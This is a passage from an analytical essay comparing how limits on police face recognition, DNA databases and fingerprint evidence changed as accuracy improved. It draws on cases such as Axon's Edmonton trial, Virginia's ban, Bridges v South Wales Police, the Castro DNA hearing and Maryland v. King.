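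In December 2025 Axon began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, summed up the 2019 decision as "not yet". His reasons for resuming were that the software had become "significantly more accurate", oversight rules were clearer, police wanted the tool, polls showed public support, and other organisations were using face recognition anyway. The claim about accuracy is plausible. If errors fell as fast as they did in NIST's tests, they would have dropped to about a tenth of their 2019 level, though a camera on a moving officer's chest takes worse pictures than those tests mostly use.

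The other conditions had changed less, as the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* and Smith's own post show.

| What the board wanted in 2019 | Position when the trial began |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith said the software had improved, and the board's former chair asked Axon to publish its evaluations |
| Equal performance across groups | Axon said distance, lighting and angle could reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
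| Evidence of benefits | Axon hoped the trial would provide it |
| Limits on customisation by police | Each police force would choose its own watchlist |
| An open democratic decision | Police sent a privacy assessment to the regulator on the day they announced the trial |

Barry Friedman, the former chair, said that neither police nor vendors should make this decision alone. He and seven other members had resigned in 2022 over Axon's plans for a drone armed with a Taser, so most of the people who had set the conditions were no longer there to judge whether Axon had met them.

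Edmonton's police designed the trial cautiously. According to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers wore the cameras, which searched for matches only while actively recording. The officers received no alerts, and trained colleagues reviewed the results later. Police used the cameras only in daylight. About nine in ten people on the watchlists (6,341) were there because of a safety flag, such as "violent or assaultive" or "escape risk", and the other 724 had at least one serious warrant.

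The trial has so far produced too little public evidence to show whether the system met the 2019 accuracy standard, although the expectation that it might was enough to restart the work. A fault stopped the matching for a week, and police asked for three more weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. A report on the results was still outstanding in April 2026.

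People who object to identification itself were no more satisfied than before. EFF (2025) warned that the cameras could let officers instantly identify anyone they met. *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab researcher Kate Robertson told CBC this was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. Smith plans to immediately discard any face that does not resemble someone on the watchlist, but this would not protect a person whom police have listed for a poor reason.

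Axon's rival Motorola Solutions told the Associated Press that it could also add face recognition to its cameras but had chosen on ethical principle not to use it for "proactive identification". This position had lasted longer than Axon's, but Motorola did not rule out changing it. A company may find such a commitment easier to keep when its customers are not asking for the technology.

### The pauses at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

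In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their face recognition business within days of each other. The Associated Press attributes the pauses partly to pressure from civil liberties groups and a wider debate about racial injustice, and lists biased results among the main concerns. Critics often remember the pauses as decisions about unreliable software.

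The companies' own statements were mostly about how people might use the software. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that IBM would stop offering general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He also called for bias testing. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

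Better accuracy gave Amazon and Microsoft no direct reason to lift their limits on police use, because they had asked for legislation. Amazon made its pause indefinite in 2021. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company took a contract with the British Home Office to build a biometrics platform that included face matching, and said this was not mass surveillance. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon said the project did not break its pause on police use.

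These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether better software undermines a limit based on unreliability. A more important factor was that IBM and Amazon had each defined their limits loosely enough to accept government work.

### Virginia's ban

In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless the legislature explicitly authorised it. In March 2022, eight months after the ban took effect, lawmakers voted to replace it with rules permitting certain uses.

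Improved accuracy cannot explain why Virginia relaxed its ban on facial recognition. At the pace of NIST's tests, errors fall by about a fifth in eight months, and supporters of the change did not claim even that much improvement. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports that several lawmakers said they had always seen the ban as a temporary measure while they evaluated the technology. Senator Scott Surovell, who sponsored the bill, said it would help police solve and prosecute crimes more efficiently. Delegate Glenn Davis argued that officers already searched social media photos by hand and that the software would only save them the work.

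The concerns about error came from opponents. Delegate Marcia Price cited the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, and others cited higher error rates for people of colour, although they also raised privacy and civil rights. The new law addressed error with a technical standard. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology*, in the version in effect until July 2026, required software to find at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and to perform similarly across demographic groups. The 98% requirement limited how many true matches the software could miss, but not how many false matches it could return.

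The law that replaced the ban with an accuracy test also listed 14 authorised uses, such as identifying a crime victim or a person whom police reasonably suspected of a crime. It barred police from tracking an identified person through public spaces in real time and from building a database of faces from live video. Police could not use a match to help establish probable cause for a warrant. An operator who searched for an unauthorised reason committed a misdemeanour and was to be dismissed for a second violation. So an objection based partly on error led to a law that was weaker than the ban but still limited how police could use the technology.

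Few Virginia police departments used face recognition once the law allowed it. The law let local agencies use it from January 2023 if they adopted a sufficiently strict policy, and required them to publish details of their searches. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The state police had the software, reported no searches, and gave it up in March 2024.

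The department then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments and got 154 usable answers. Three said they had used face recognition. Two of these had withheld their data because of ongoing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third hadn't known that it had to report. Of the 151 that had not used it, 132 had never looked into it. Their reasons, of which a department could give several, were mostly practical:

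| Reason for not looking into face recognition | Departments (of 132) |
|---|---|
| No money | 67 |
| Never considered it | 57 |
| Not enough staff | 37 |
| Not useful for the crimes they investigate | 22 |
| Difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules | 8 at most |

Another 19 departments had looked into face recognition and decided against it, 13 of them for lack of money. One department mentioned accuracy in a comment, and it was also worried about cost. Of the 132, 106 said they would not look into the technology in the next two years and 26 said they would.

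These answers are self-reported, and a police department has some reason not to admit to searches it should have published. But the survey explicitly asked about searches that another agency or a company had run for a department, the easiest kind to overlook. The results suggest that removing a legal limit does not by itself lead to wide use, at least among small police departments with little money. They also give the state no evidence of whether its safeguards work. The department had no data on accuracy or demographic differences, so it made no recommendations, and the reporting duty was due to expire in July 2026.

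### British courts and police

In the United Kingdom, the most important case combined objections about error and about use. South Wales Police had twice used live face recognition in Cardiff when Ed Bridges, a local campaigner, was nearby, once on a shopping street and once at a protest outside an arms fair. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that this use was unlawful. It found that police policy left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force had broken its legal duty by never taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the judges had no clear evidence that it was.

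The court rejected Bridges' argument that the scanning was a disproportionate intrusion. It thought the effect on him was negligible and did not become weightier because thousands of other people experienced it too. That reasoning matters for critics who think scanning crowds is wrong however well the software works, because the court decided the case on defects that a police force could repair.

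Police fixed both defects. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, issued guidance on watchlists and locations in 2022. The National Physical Laboratory's favourable 2023 test supplied the missing check for bias. South Wales Police, which had stopped live scanning after the ruling, later resumed it. The objection about discretion concerned how police used the technology, and a written policy dealt with it about as quickly as a laboratory test dealt with the objection about bias.

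A later case tested how much such a policy had to restrict police. The Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in 2024 after a false match. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's use of live face recognition, arguing that its policy still left officers too much choice about where to scan. The High Court dismissed the challenge in April 2026. Their argument would have been the same even if the software had recognised Thompson correctly.

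Essex Police's pause was more directly about reliability. The force stopped live scanning in 2026 over possible bias in software from Corsight, which also supplied the Edmonton trial, and later resumed it. Essex had earlier reported only one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. One false match is too few to show whether errors fall unevenly on different groups. The reliability objection persuaded the force to stop without a court order, which objections to crowd scanning itself have rarely done, but the pause was short.

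The clearest British rules are for live scanning, and the police still lack adequate rules for some searches. The Information Commissioner's Office audited five forces and gave Greater Manchester Police a "limited" rating for retrospective searches. The force had no policy for searching the national database and had not defined who was responsible for the technology. The office made 107 recommendations across the audits, and the forces accepted 93 fully and 14 in part.

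In November 2026 the British government announced a broader set of limits. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new law will require police use of face recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers scan an area only if they believe wanted people could be there. Independent testers will have to check police technologies for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog will advise on standards and could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. Ministers will write a legal code of practice for police and another for businesses.

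The UK plan tightens the rules even though the software has improved, which seems to contradict the idea that rules weaken as accuracy improves. But the government is also expanding police use of face recognition, which the rules make more acceptable. It is paying £11 million to triple the number of vans with live face recognition, and it intends to offer forces a new retrospective algorithm that it describes as unbiased. In Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, Simon Randall, who runs the technology company Pimloc, points out that the government has not yet explained who may see the data, how they may reuse it, or how long they may keep it.

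The Home Office bases its case for wider use mainly on arrests. It says fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that crime there fell 10.5% from the year before. Without figures for similar places that had no cameras, nobody can say how much of that fall the cameras caused. The department also claims the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. But the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live scanning in the year to September 2025, and Biometric Update found perhaps a few dozen more at other forces. The government has admitted that it keeps no central count. Retrospective searches might account for the rest, but the published figures do not show that they do.

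### Limits that rested on other grounds

In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own police from using face recognition. Its ordinance found that the danger to civil rights and liberties outweighed the claimed benefits, and that the technology threatened people's freedom from constant government monitoring, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. The city's stated reasons also included racial injustice, but error was not the main one.

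San Francisco's ban remains law. In 2024, however, *The Washington Post* reported that the city's officers had asked other police agencies at least five times to run searches for them. Police in Austin, Texas, which banned the technology in 2020, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of searches a large police department may run, so both bans probably prevented most of the use they targeted. They did not prevent all of it, because other forces could still use the software and share the results.

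San Francisco has also loosened the rules around its ban. In late 2019 the city amended the ordinance to fix a drafting mistake that had outlawed officials' phones with face unlocking. A larger change came in March 2024, when voters passed Proposition E, which lets police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval for a policy on it. Its supporters campaigned on crime and police staffing, and accuracy played little part in the campaign.

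Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans police from using live remote identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority, and a member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

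Recital 32 of the Act, which explains the ban, begins with the effect on private life, the feeling of constant surveillance, and the risk that people will stay away from public assemblies. It then adds that technical inaccuracies can produce biased and discriminatory results. The first three reasons would apply even to a perfect system, so the European Union would still have a stated reason for keeping the ban if the software became unbiased.

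The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban on live identification with no exceptions, but governments insisted on the exceptions in the negotiations that followed. The ban covers only live use, so police can still search recorded images under different rules. In a clear case of misuse, Hungary changed its law in 2025 to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this breached the AI Act, but part of the dispute was whether Hungary's system counted as live identification.

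A use-based limit on British police has also been poorly enforced. In 2012 the High Court ruled that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people who had never been convicted. Fourteen years later, Merseyside Police have avoided using face recognition because they hold about 300,000 mugshots that they should have deleted, Biometric Update reported. The rule has therefore restrained one force, but for most of that time police across the country kept large numbers of such images in searchable galleries.

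### Other explanations for the changes

The cases do not divide neatly into reliability-based limits that failed and use-based limits that held.

| Limit | Main stated reason | Did anyone cite better accuracy for the change? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, 2019 | Error | Yes, in 2025 | Police demand, and growing use elsewhere |
| Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | No adequate law | No | Government customers outside the terms of the pause |
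| Virginia, 2021 | Mixed | No | Crime, and a view that the ban was temporary |
| Essex, 2026 | Bias | Not clear | The force itself decided when to resume |
| *Bridges*, 2020 | Discretion and unchecked bias | Partly, through the 2023 test | A new written policy |
| San Francisco, 2019 | Civil liberties | No | Crime, and help from other police forces |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Mostly surveillance | No | Pressure from national governments |

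Crime politics probably explains what became of these limits better than accuracy does. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, when the city's murder rate was high. Supporters of police use in Virginia also talked about solving crimes. Lobbying matters too, and it does not always favour better software. British police forces, for example, argued for keeping a biased system. Scottish police have still not adopted live face recognition, although no specific law forbids it. They are considering their options, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish police pilot BriefCam video analytics as lawmakers resist LFR legislation*, and Scotland's biometrics commissioner wants a law before they adopt it.

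The form of a limit may matter as much as its justification. Axon said "not yet", Amazon announced a one-year pause, and Virginia's lawmakers described their ban as temporary. People who object to errors tend to ask for a pause, because errors can be fixed, whereas people who object to surveillance tend to ask for a ban. A pause is easier to end than a ban, so limits based on unreliability might end sooner even if nobody checked whether the software had improved. This would be a weakness of arguing from error, but a different one from the weakness critics usually describe.

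Accuracy might also have influenced these decisions indirectly. Police want a tool more if it finds the right person, and politicians are more willing to defend it. Surovell would have found it harder to call face recognition important for investigations if it had still performed as badly as it did in 2010. A politician who gives crime as a reason may be relying on accuracy without mentioning it, so the influence of accuracy is hard to demonstrate or rule out in any of these cases.

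A limit based on error gives its opponents a condition that they can meet, or claim to meet. This conclusion is narrower and more reliable than the claim that reliability-based rules lose force. Axon used such a condition when it resumed work without publishing proof, and British police used one more properly when they commissioned a test. A limit based on too much discretion has the same weakness, because a policy can meet its condition. A limit based on identification itself has no such condition, so opponents have to defeat it politically or go around it, which they have sometimes done.

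### A comparison that would isolate the stated reason

Several American states and dozens of cities have tried to restrict police use of face recognition, enough for a better test than a handful of famous cases. Researchers could collect every limit adopted between 2019 and 2021 and have readers who do not know what happened later classify the stated reason for each, based on its text and the debate over it. They would then record when each limit was loosened, repealed or evaded, and compare places similar in size, crime trends, party control and the strictness of the original rule. If the claim is right, error-based limits would fail faster than others, and the gap would widen as the error rates NIST measured fell. If both kinds failed at the same pace after local increases in crime, crime politics would be the better explanation.

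The main difficulty is that places did not choose their reasons for limiting face recognition at random. A city that distrusts its police may be more likely both to object to surveillance and to keep any ban it adopts. Matching places on party control only partly solves this. Comparing individual legislators would help, because members of the same chamber face the same crime rate and the same lobbyists. In Virginia, for example, researchers could check whether members who defended the 2021 ban by citing errors were more likely to vote for the 2022 law than members who defended it by citing privacy. If most of the members who switched had talked only about privacy, the stated reason probably made little difference.

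An experiment could randomly give half of its participants an argument for a ban based on wrongful arrests and the other half an argument based on tracking, then ask whether they supported one. Researchers would next tell everyone that an independent laboratory had found the software almost free of errors, and ask again. If the claim is right, support should fall more among those who read about wrongful arrests. This would measure opinion rather than legislation, but it would separate the effect of the argument from differences between the places where each argument tends to be made.

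Any of these studies would have to measure actual use as well as the law. Counting only repeals would make San Francisco's ban look fully effective and Virginia's new law look like a large expansion. Counting searches, including those other agencies run on request, would give a truer picture of both.

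## Fingerprints and DNA, from reliability to database scope

Police have used DNA profiling since the 1980s, longer than they have used face recognition. At first, American scientists argued about whether laboratories could do it reliably. By the mid-1990s most of them thought so, and the argument has since moved to whose DNA the government may keep. By contrast, courts accepted fingerprinting, and police collected millions of prints, long before anyone measured how often examiners were wrong.

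### The Castro hearing

In February 1987 somebody stabbed Vilma Ponce, who was seven months pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Police arrested Joseph Castro and noticed what looked like blood on his watch. He said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a commercial laboratory, announced that DNA from the stain matched Ponce's. Its scientists put the odds against a coincidence at 100 million to one, according to Julia King's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

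The test relied on places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies between people. An enzyme cut the DNA into fragments, and an electric current pulled them through a gel, with the shorter ones moving further. Radioactive probes marked the fragments' positions as bands on X-ray film. If two samples produced bands in the same places, they might have come from the same person.

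Castro's lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, challenged the result in a hearing that lasted 12 weeks. At one site the film showed two bands that may have come from contamination, and Lifecodes had not run the tests that could have shown whether they did. The laboratory had tried to determine the sex of the person whose blood was on the watch without running both a male and a female control. It had also used one rule to declare a match and a different one to calculate how common the pattern was. Expert witnesses met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement rejecting the match, according to Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017).

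The New York Supreme Court (1989), a trial court despite its name, found that the theory behind DNA identification was sound and that reliable techniques existed, but that this laboratory had not followed them. It barred the evidence that the blood was Ponce's but admitted the simpler finding that it was not Castro's. Castro pleaded guilty, so no jury heard either finding.

The ruling was a defeat for Lifecodes but not for DNA profiling, because laboratories could meet the requirements it set for getting a match into court.

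### How rare is a matching profile?

A jury also needs to know how many other people would match. Laboratories estimated this by multiplying how common the suspect's pattern is at each site. If 4% of people share the pattern at one site, 6% at a second and 4% at a third, multiplying gives about 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is correct only if the patterns are independent. *DNA Typing*, a chapter of a 1992 National Research Council report, gives the example of a population where one person in ten has blond hair, one in ten has blue eyes and one in ten has fair skin. Multiplying gives one in 1,000 for all three, but the true figure is higher because the traits tend to occur together.

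Lewontin and Hartl (1991), in *Population genetics in forensic DNA typing*, argued that DNA patterns could have the same problem, because ethnic subgroups differ genetically and people often marry within them. Other geneticists thought the effect was too small to matter. In one Manhattan murder investigation, estimates of the probability of a coincidental match ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 739 billion, depending on the method.

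The 1992 committee assumed for the sake of argument that the critics were right. Under its "ceiling principle", laboratories were to use the highest frequency found for each variant in any of 15 to 20 populations, with a minimum of 5%, or 10% until those data had been collected. This favored the defendant but weakened the prosecution's evidence very little. A site where a person has two different variants, both at the 10% minimum, contributes a factor of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2%. Four such sites give 1 in 6.25 million, and six give about 1 in 15.6 billion.

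In 1994, Eric Lander, a geneticist who had testified for Castro's defence, and Bruce Budowle, an architect of the FBI's DNA programme, declared in *Nature* that the "DNA fingerprinting wars are over". According to BioWorld (1994), they argued that American courts had unanimously accepted the technique since the 1992 report, and that a jury needed to know only that a pattern was very rare. They wrote that it made no difference whether the pattern occurred in one person in 10,000 or one in 100 million if police had identified the suspect by other means. That condition became more important as police began finding suspects by searching databases.

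The announcement was a little early, as Balding and Donnelly wrote in *How convincing is DNA evidence?* the same year that courts had been misled about the strength of the evidence. The FBI's director had already asked for a second report, partly because critics thought the ceiling principle was arbitrary. In the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), a new committee dropped the principle because there was now enough data to do without it. Of 58 million comparisons between profiles in existing databases, only two were possible matches at four sites, and none matched at five or six. The committee concluded that a properly calculated probability was right to within a factor of about ten.

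The two disputes ended because scientists fixed specific faults.

| Fault | Repair that the 1996 committee described or recommended |
|---|---|
| Laboratories skipped controls | Written standards, accreditation and regular proficiency tests |
| Nobody could check a disputed result | Splitting samples so that another laboratory could retest them |
| Analysts had to judge whether blurred bands lined up | New markers with repeats that a laboratory could count exactly |
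| Little was known about ethnic subgroups | More population data, and a correction for shared ancestry |

Better testing also protected innocent people. According to the FBI, DNA cleared about a third of the primary suspects in rape cases. Scheck and Neufeld, who did much to discredit the Castro match, went on to found the Innocence Project. By 2017 it had helped exonerate 350 people, 20 of whom had spent time on death row.

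### From convicted offenders to people under arrest

The FBI's Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) lets American laboratories compare profiles from crime scenes with those of known people. Local laboratories send profiles to a state database, and states send them on to a national one. Each state decides whose DNA its database may hold, and federal law sets the rules for the national one, as the Congressional Research Service's *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice* (2016) explains. Early state laws mostly covered people convicted of sexual or violent crimes. Legislatures then added other felonies, and later people who had been arrested but not convicted.

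Pryor, Ranka and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the national figures in *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025*, checking archived FBI web pages against published totals.

| Date | Offender profiles | Arrestee profiles | Crime scene profiles | Investigations aided so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 441,181 | Not reported | 21,625 | 1,573 |
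| December 2006 | 3,977,435 | 54,313 | 160,582 | 45,364 |
| December 2012 | 10,086,404 | 1,332,721 | 446,689 | 190,560 |
| February 2024 | 17 million | 5 million | 1.3 million | 680,000 |

The total is large enough to show that the database helps police, although an investigation "aided" does not necessarily end in a conviction. The database may also prevent crime. When Denmark began taking DNA from many more of the people it charged, researchers found that being in the database reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42%. This supports Bambauer's view that detection deters crime, and it is a stronger argument for a large database than a list of solved cases.

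Britain moved faster than the United States, opening its national DNA database in 1995. From 2001, police in England and Wales could keep a person's DNA even after an acquittal. Two people sampled that year took the government to the European Court of Human Rights. One, known as S, was arrested at 11 for attempted robbery and later acquitted, and prosecutors dropped the case against the other, Michael Marper. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), 17 judges ruled unanimously that keeping their DNA and fingerprints violated their right to private life, without requiring either to show that anyone had misidentified him. The judges objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" power, which applied whatever the person's age or the seriousness of the alleged offence.

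Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police must generally delete the profiles of people who have not been convicted, though they can keep some for three to five years if the alleged offence was serious. They must destroy biological samples within six months. The government deleted about 1.7 million profiles of innocent adults and children, roughly a quarter of the database, along with a similar number of fingerprint records. It also destroyed more than 7 million samples. Profiles of convicted adults stay on the database indefinitely, however, and it has grown again since.

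The US Supreme Court went the other way in *Maryland v. King* (2013). Police had arrested Alonzo King for threatening people with a shotgun and swabbed his cheek, and his DNA profile matched an unsolved rape from 2003. By five votes to four, the justices allowed police to take DNA from people arrested for serious offences. Justice Anthony Kennedy compared the swab with fingerprinting and photographing at booking, and wrote that the usefulness of DNA identification was "already undisputed". That would have been much harder to say if laboratories had still been making the mistakes found in *Castro*.

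Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought it absurd to call this identification, because police knew who King was and the match came almost four months after his arrest. He argued that the real purpose was to look for evidence of other crimes without any reason to suspect King of them, an objection that would apply equally to an infallible test. Scalia also noted that Maryland could have taken King's DNA anyway if it had convicted him, so the practical effect of the ruling fell on people who were arrested and then acquitted. He predicted that the limit to serious offences would not last.

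Researchers know little about who is in these databases. Pryor and colleagues found only one compilation of their racial composition, by the law professor Erin Murphy and a co-author, who asked all 50 states and got answers from seven. Murphy and the co-author estimated that states take DNA from Black people at two to three times the rate for white people. More accurate laboratory work does not change that ratio, which depends on whom police arrest and prosecutors convict.

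### Finding people through their relatives

Close relatives share more DNA than strangers do, so a database profile that partly matches a crime scene sample may belong to the culprit's brother or son. In 2010 Los Angeles police identified the serial killer known as the Grim Sleeper this way, because California had his son's profile. These familial searches extend a database's reach to people who have never been arrested. Some states allow them, Maryland forbids them, and many have no explicit rule.

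Genetic genealogy can identify much more distant relatives than a police DNA profile can. A police profile covers about 20 sites, enough to recognise a parent, child or sibling. Consumer ancestry tests read hundreds of thousands of sites, enough to recognise third cousins, who share great-great-grandparents. In 2018, investigators uploaded a profile made from old crime scene DNA to GEDmatch, a website where people look for relatives. They found distant cousins of the unknown man, built family trees, and arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer who later admitted to the murders attributed to the Golden State Killer.

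Soon afterwards, *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) estimated how many other people could be found this way. It used data from 1.28 million customers of consumer DNA tests and projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. The study also found that a database covering about 2% of a population would give nearly everyone in that population such a match, according to Lab Manager's *Crime and Privacy*. For Americans of European descent, that is about 3 million profiles, Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* reported.

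A simplified calculation shows why so few are enough. Suppose a person has n living relatives close enough for the test to detect, and each has independently joined the database with probability c. The chance that at least one is in it is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. With 200 such relatives, a rough assumption, the results are:

| Share of the population in the database | Chance of finding a relative |
|---|---|
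| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.6% | 70% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 2% | 98% |

The 1.28 million customers were equivalent to roughly 0.6% of Americans of European descent, so the formula gives a somewhat higher answer than the published 60%. One reason is that when one person takes a test, their relatives often do too, so the database reaches fewer families than its size suggests. The estimate also does not apply to groups who rarely buy these tests.

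A third-cousin match may leave hundreds of candidates, which investigators narrow down using family trees, age, sex and location. Erlich's team showed that this could work by identifying an anonymous woman from research data that anyone could download. The same search can also lead police to the wrong person. In 2014 a partial match in a private database led Idaho police to suspect Michael Usry, a filmmaker, of a 1996 murder, until a DNA test cleared him. In 2019 genetic genealogy identified another man, who confessed, and a court exonerated Christopher Tapp, who had spent about 20 years in prison for the murder.

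The scope of these searches depends on rules that private companies can change. GEDmatch at first allowed police to look for murderers and rapists, then made an exception for an assault in Utah. After complaints in May 2019, it excluded users from police searches unless they opted in. By that November, about 185,000 of some 1.3 million had opted in. On the rough assumptions above, the change would have cut the chance of finding a relative from about 70% to 16%. But by then a Florida detective had obtained a warrant to search the whole site, including users who had not opted in.

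Consent also cannot protect people here as it does elsewhere, because cousins who take a DNA test expose relatives who never do. A small minority of willing people is enough to expose almost everybody else. The public may accept this for the worst crimes. The bioethicist Amy McGuire told the Associated Press (2018) that her survey found most people supported such searches, with much higher support for violent crimes than nonviolent ones.

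### DNA from immigration detention

Detained immigrants account for the fastest recent growth in the American DNA database. A rule change in 2020 ended an exemption that had kept most of them out, and officers began swabbing almost everyone DHS detained. Lawfare's *The Department of Homeland Security Is Unlawfully Collecting DNA* points out that the FBI files these profiles under "Offender", although many of the people have not been accused of any crime.

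The FBI's detainee index grew from 23,212 profiles in August 2016 to 3,345,692 in December 2025, according to statistics published with *Raiding the Genome* (2024), from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology. Almost a million of those were added in 2025. ICE does not publish its share, but Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* reported that the centre estimated it at nearly 920,000 by subtracting known submissions from border officers. Detainees now make up more than 17% of the wider offender index. The centre projects that they could exceed a third by 2030 if collection continues at the 2025 rate, which is a large assumption because the policy changes with the president.

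DHS had described routine DNA collection as applying to people aged 14 to 79, but border officers sent the FBI profiles of 492 younger children between January 2025 and January 2026, including a four-year-old. *Raiding the U.S. Citizen Genome* (2025), from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, reports that the department also took DNA from about 2,000 US citizens between 2020 and 2024. It argues that federal law gives DHS no power to do so without an arrest, charge or conviction. Four citizens whom agents detained during protests outside an ICE building in Illinois have sued.

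An internal message strengthens Scalia's argument. In March 2025 an ICE lawyer wrote that the "primary purpose" of the power was to build a national database for solving crimes. The justices had upheld the swab in *King* mainly as a way to identify people in custody on serious charges, but many immigration detainees face no criminal charge.

### Errors that did not go away

The agreement of the 1990s covered clean samples from one person. Laboratories now also test traces from door handles and weapons that several people may have touched, so it is hard to tell which parts of the DNA pattern belong to whom. In 2013, NIST sent mock mixtures to 108 laboratories. For the most complicated one, 74 wrongly included a person whose DNA was not in the mixture. The test was deliberately hard, and many laboratories have since changed their methods, but nobody could have learned of these errors from the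 laboratories' record on simple samples.

Many laboratories now interpret mixtures with probabilistic genotyping software. It compares how likely the data would be if the suspect had contributed DNA with how likely they would be if an unknown person had. The ratio depends on the software's assumptions, including how many people contributed and how often a faint signal disappears. In a 2016 murder case in New York, one program produced evidence against Oral Nicholas Hillary and another did not. The judge excluded the incriminating result because the state police laboratory had not tested the software under its own conditions, a concern close to the third question in *Castro*.

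The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed this software in 2016. It found good evidence that the software was reliable for mixtures of DNA from up to three people, if the smallest contributor provided at least 20% of the DNA. It wanted more studies of other mixtures, preferably by people who had not developed the programs.

Larger databases create another source of error. The National Research Council recommended multiplying the probability of a chance match by the number of people searched. False matches in face recognition grow with the size of the gallery for the same reason. In 1999 British police matched a burglary to Raymond Easton, a man with advanced Parkinson's disease who lived about 200 miles away. The odds against a chance match were 37 million to one, but the database held about 700,000 people, so a search for a profile that rare would match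 someone by chance about once in 50 tries. Testing more sites cleared him. Such coincidences are extremely unlikely with today's full profiles, but not with partial ones.

Misconduct can defeat any of these improvements. In 2023 Colorado's state laboratory discovered that a long-serving analyst, Yvonne Woods, had been omitting or altering data, and its review identified problems in about 1,000 cases. The technology worked, but Woods reported results it had not produced. DNA testing therefore still causes harm through error after four decades, although much less per test than critics feared in 1989.

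### Fingerprints, where the errors came last

The Illinois Supreme Court accepted fingerprint evidence in 1911 in the appeal of Thomas Jennings, who had left prints in wet paint at the house of a man he was accused of murdering. The judges relied on expert witnesses and on the technique's use in other countries, not on any measurement of error. For decades afterward, examiners testified that their method had an error rate of zero. The FBI's fingerprint collection passed 100 million cards in the 1940s.

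Serious challenges to fingerprint evidence began only around 1999, after lawyers had learned from the DNA dispute what to ask. In January 2002 a federal judge in Philadelphia, Louis Pollak, barred examiners from telling a jury that two prints matched, but he reversed himself two months later.

The FBI then made a public mistake while investigating the 2004 Madrid bombings. Spanish police had found a print on a bag of detonators, and the FBI's computer returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners declared a match, and an independent expert appointed by the court agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. The Justice Department's inspector general later blamed the error partly on the unusual similarity of the prints, and also found that the examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's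 print to the one on the bag.

In 2009 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It also rejected the claim that fingerprint examination has a zero error rate. The first large test of fingerprint examiners followed in 2011. Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, without telling them which pairs came from the same finger. The examiners made six false matches, a rate of 0.1%, and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true pairs. A second, independent examiner would have caught each false match.

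PCAST counted only comparisons where the examiner reached a conclusion, because those are the ones a jury hears about.

| Study | False match rate among conclusive answers | Upper limit consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, 2011 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |

Most of the Miami errors may have been clerical, and without those the rate falls to about 1 in 140. PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was valid but much less certain than jurors probably believed. The volunteers in both studies knew they were being tested, so the results are weak evidence of how an examiner performs under pressure after a bombing.

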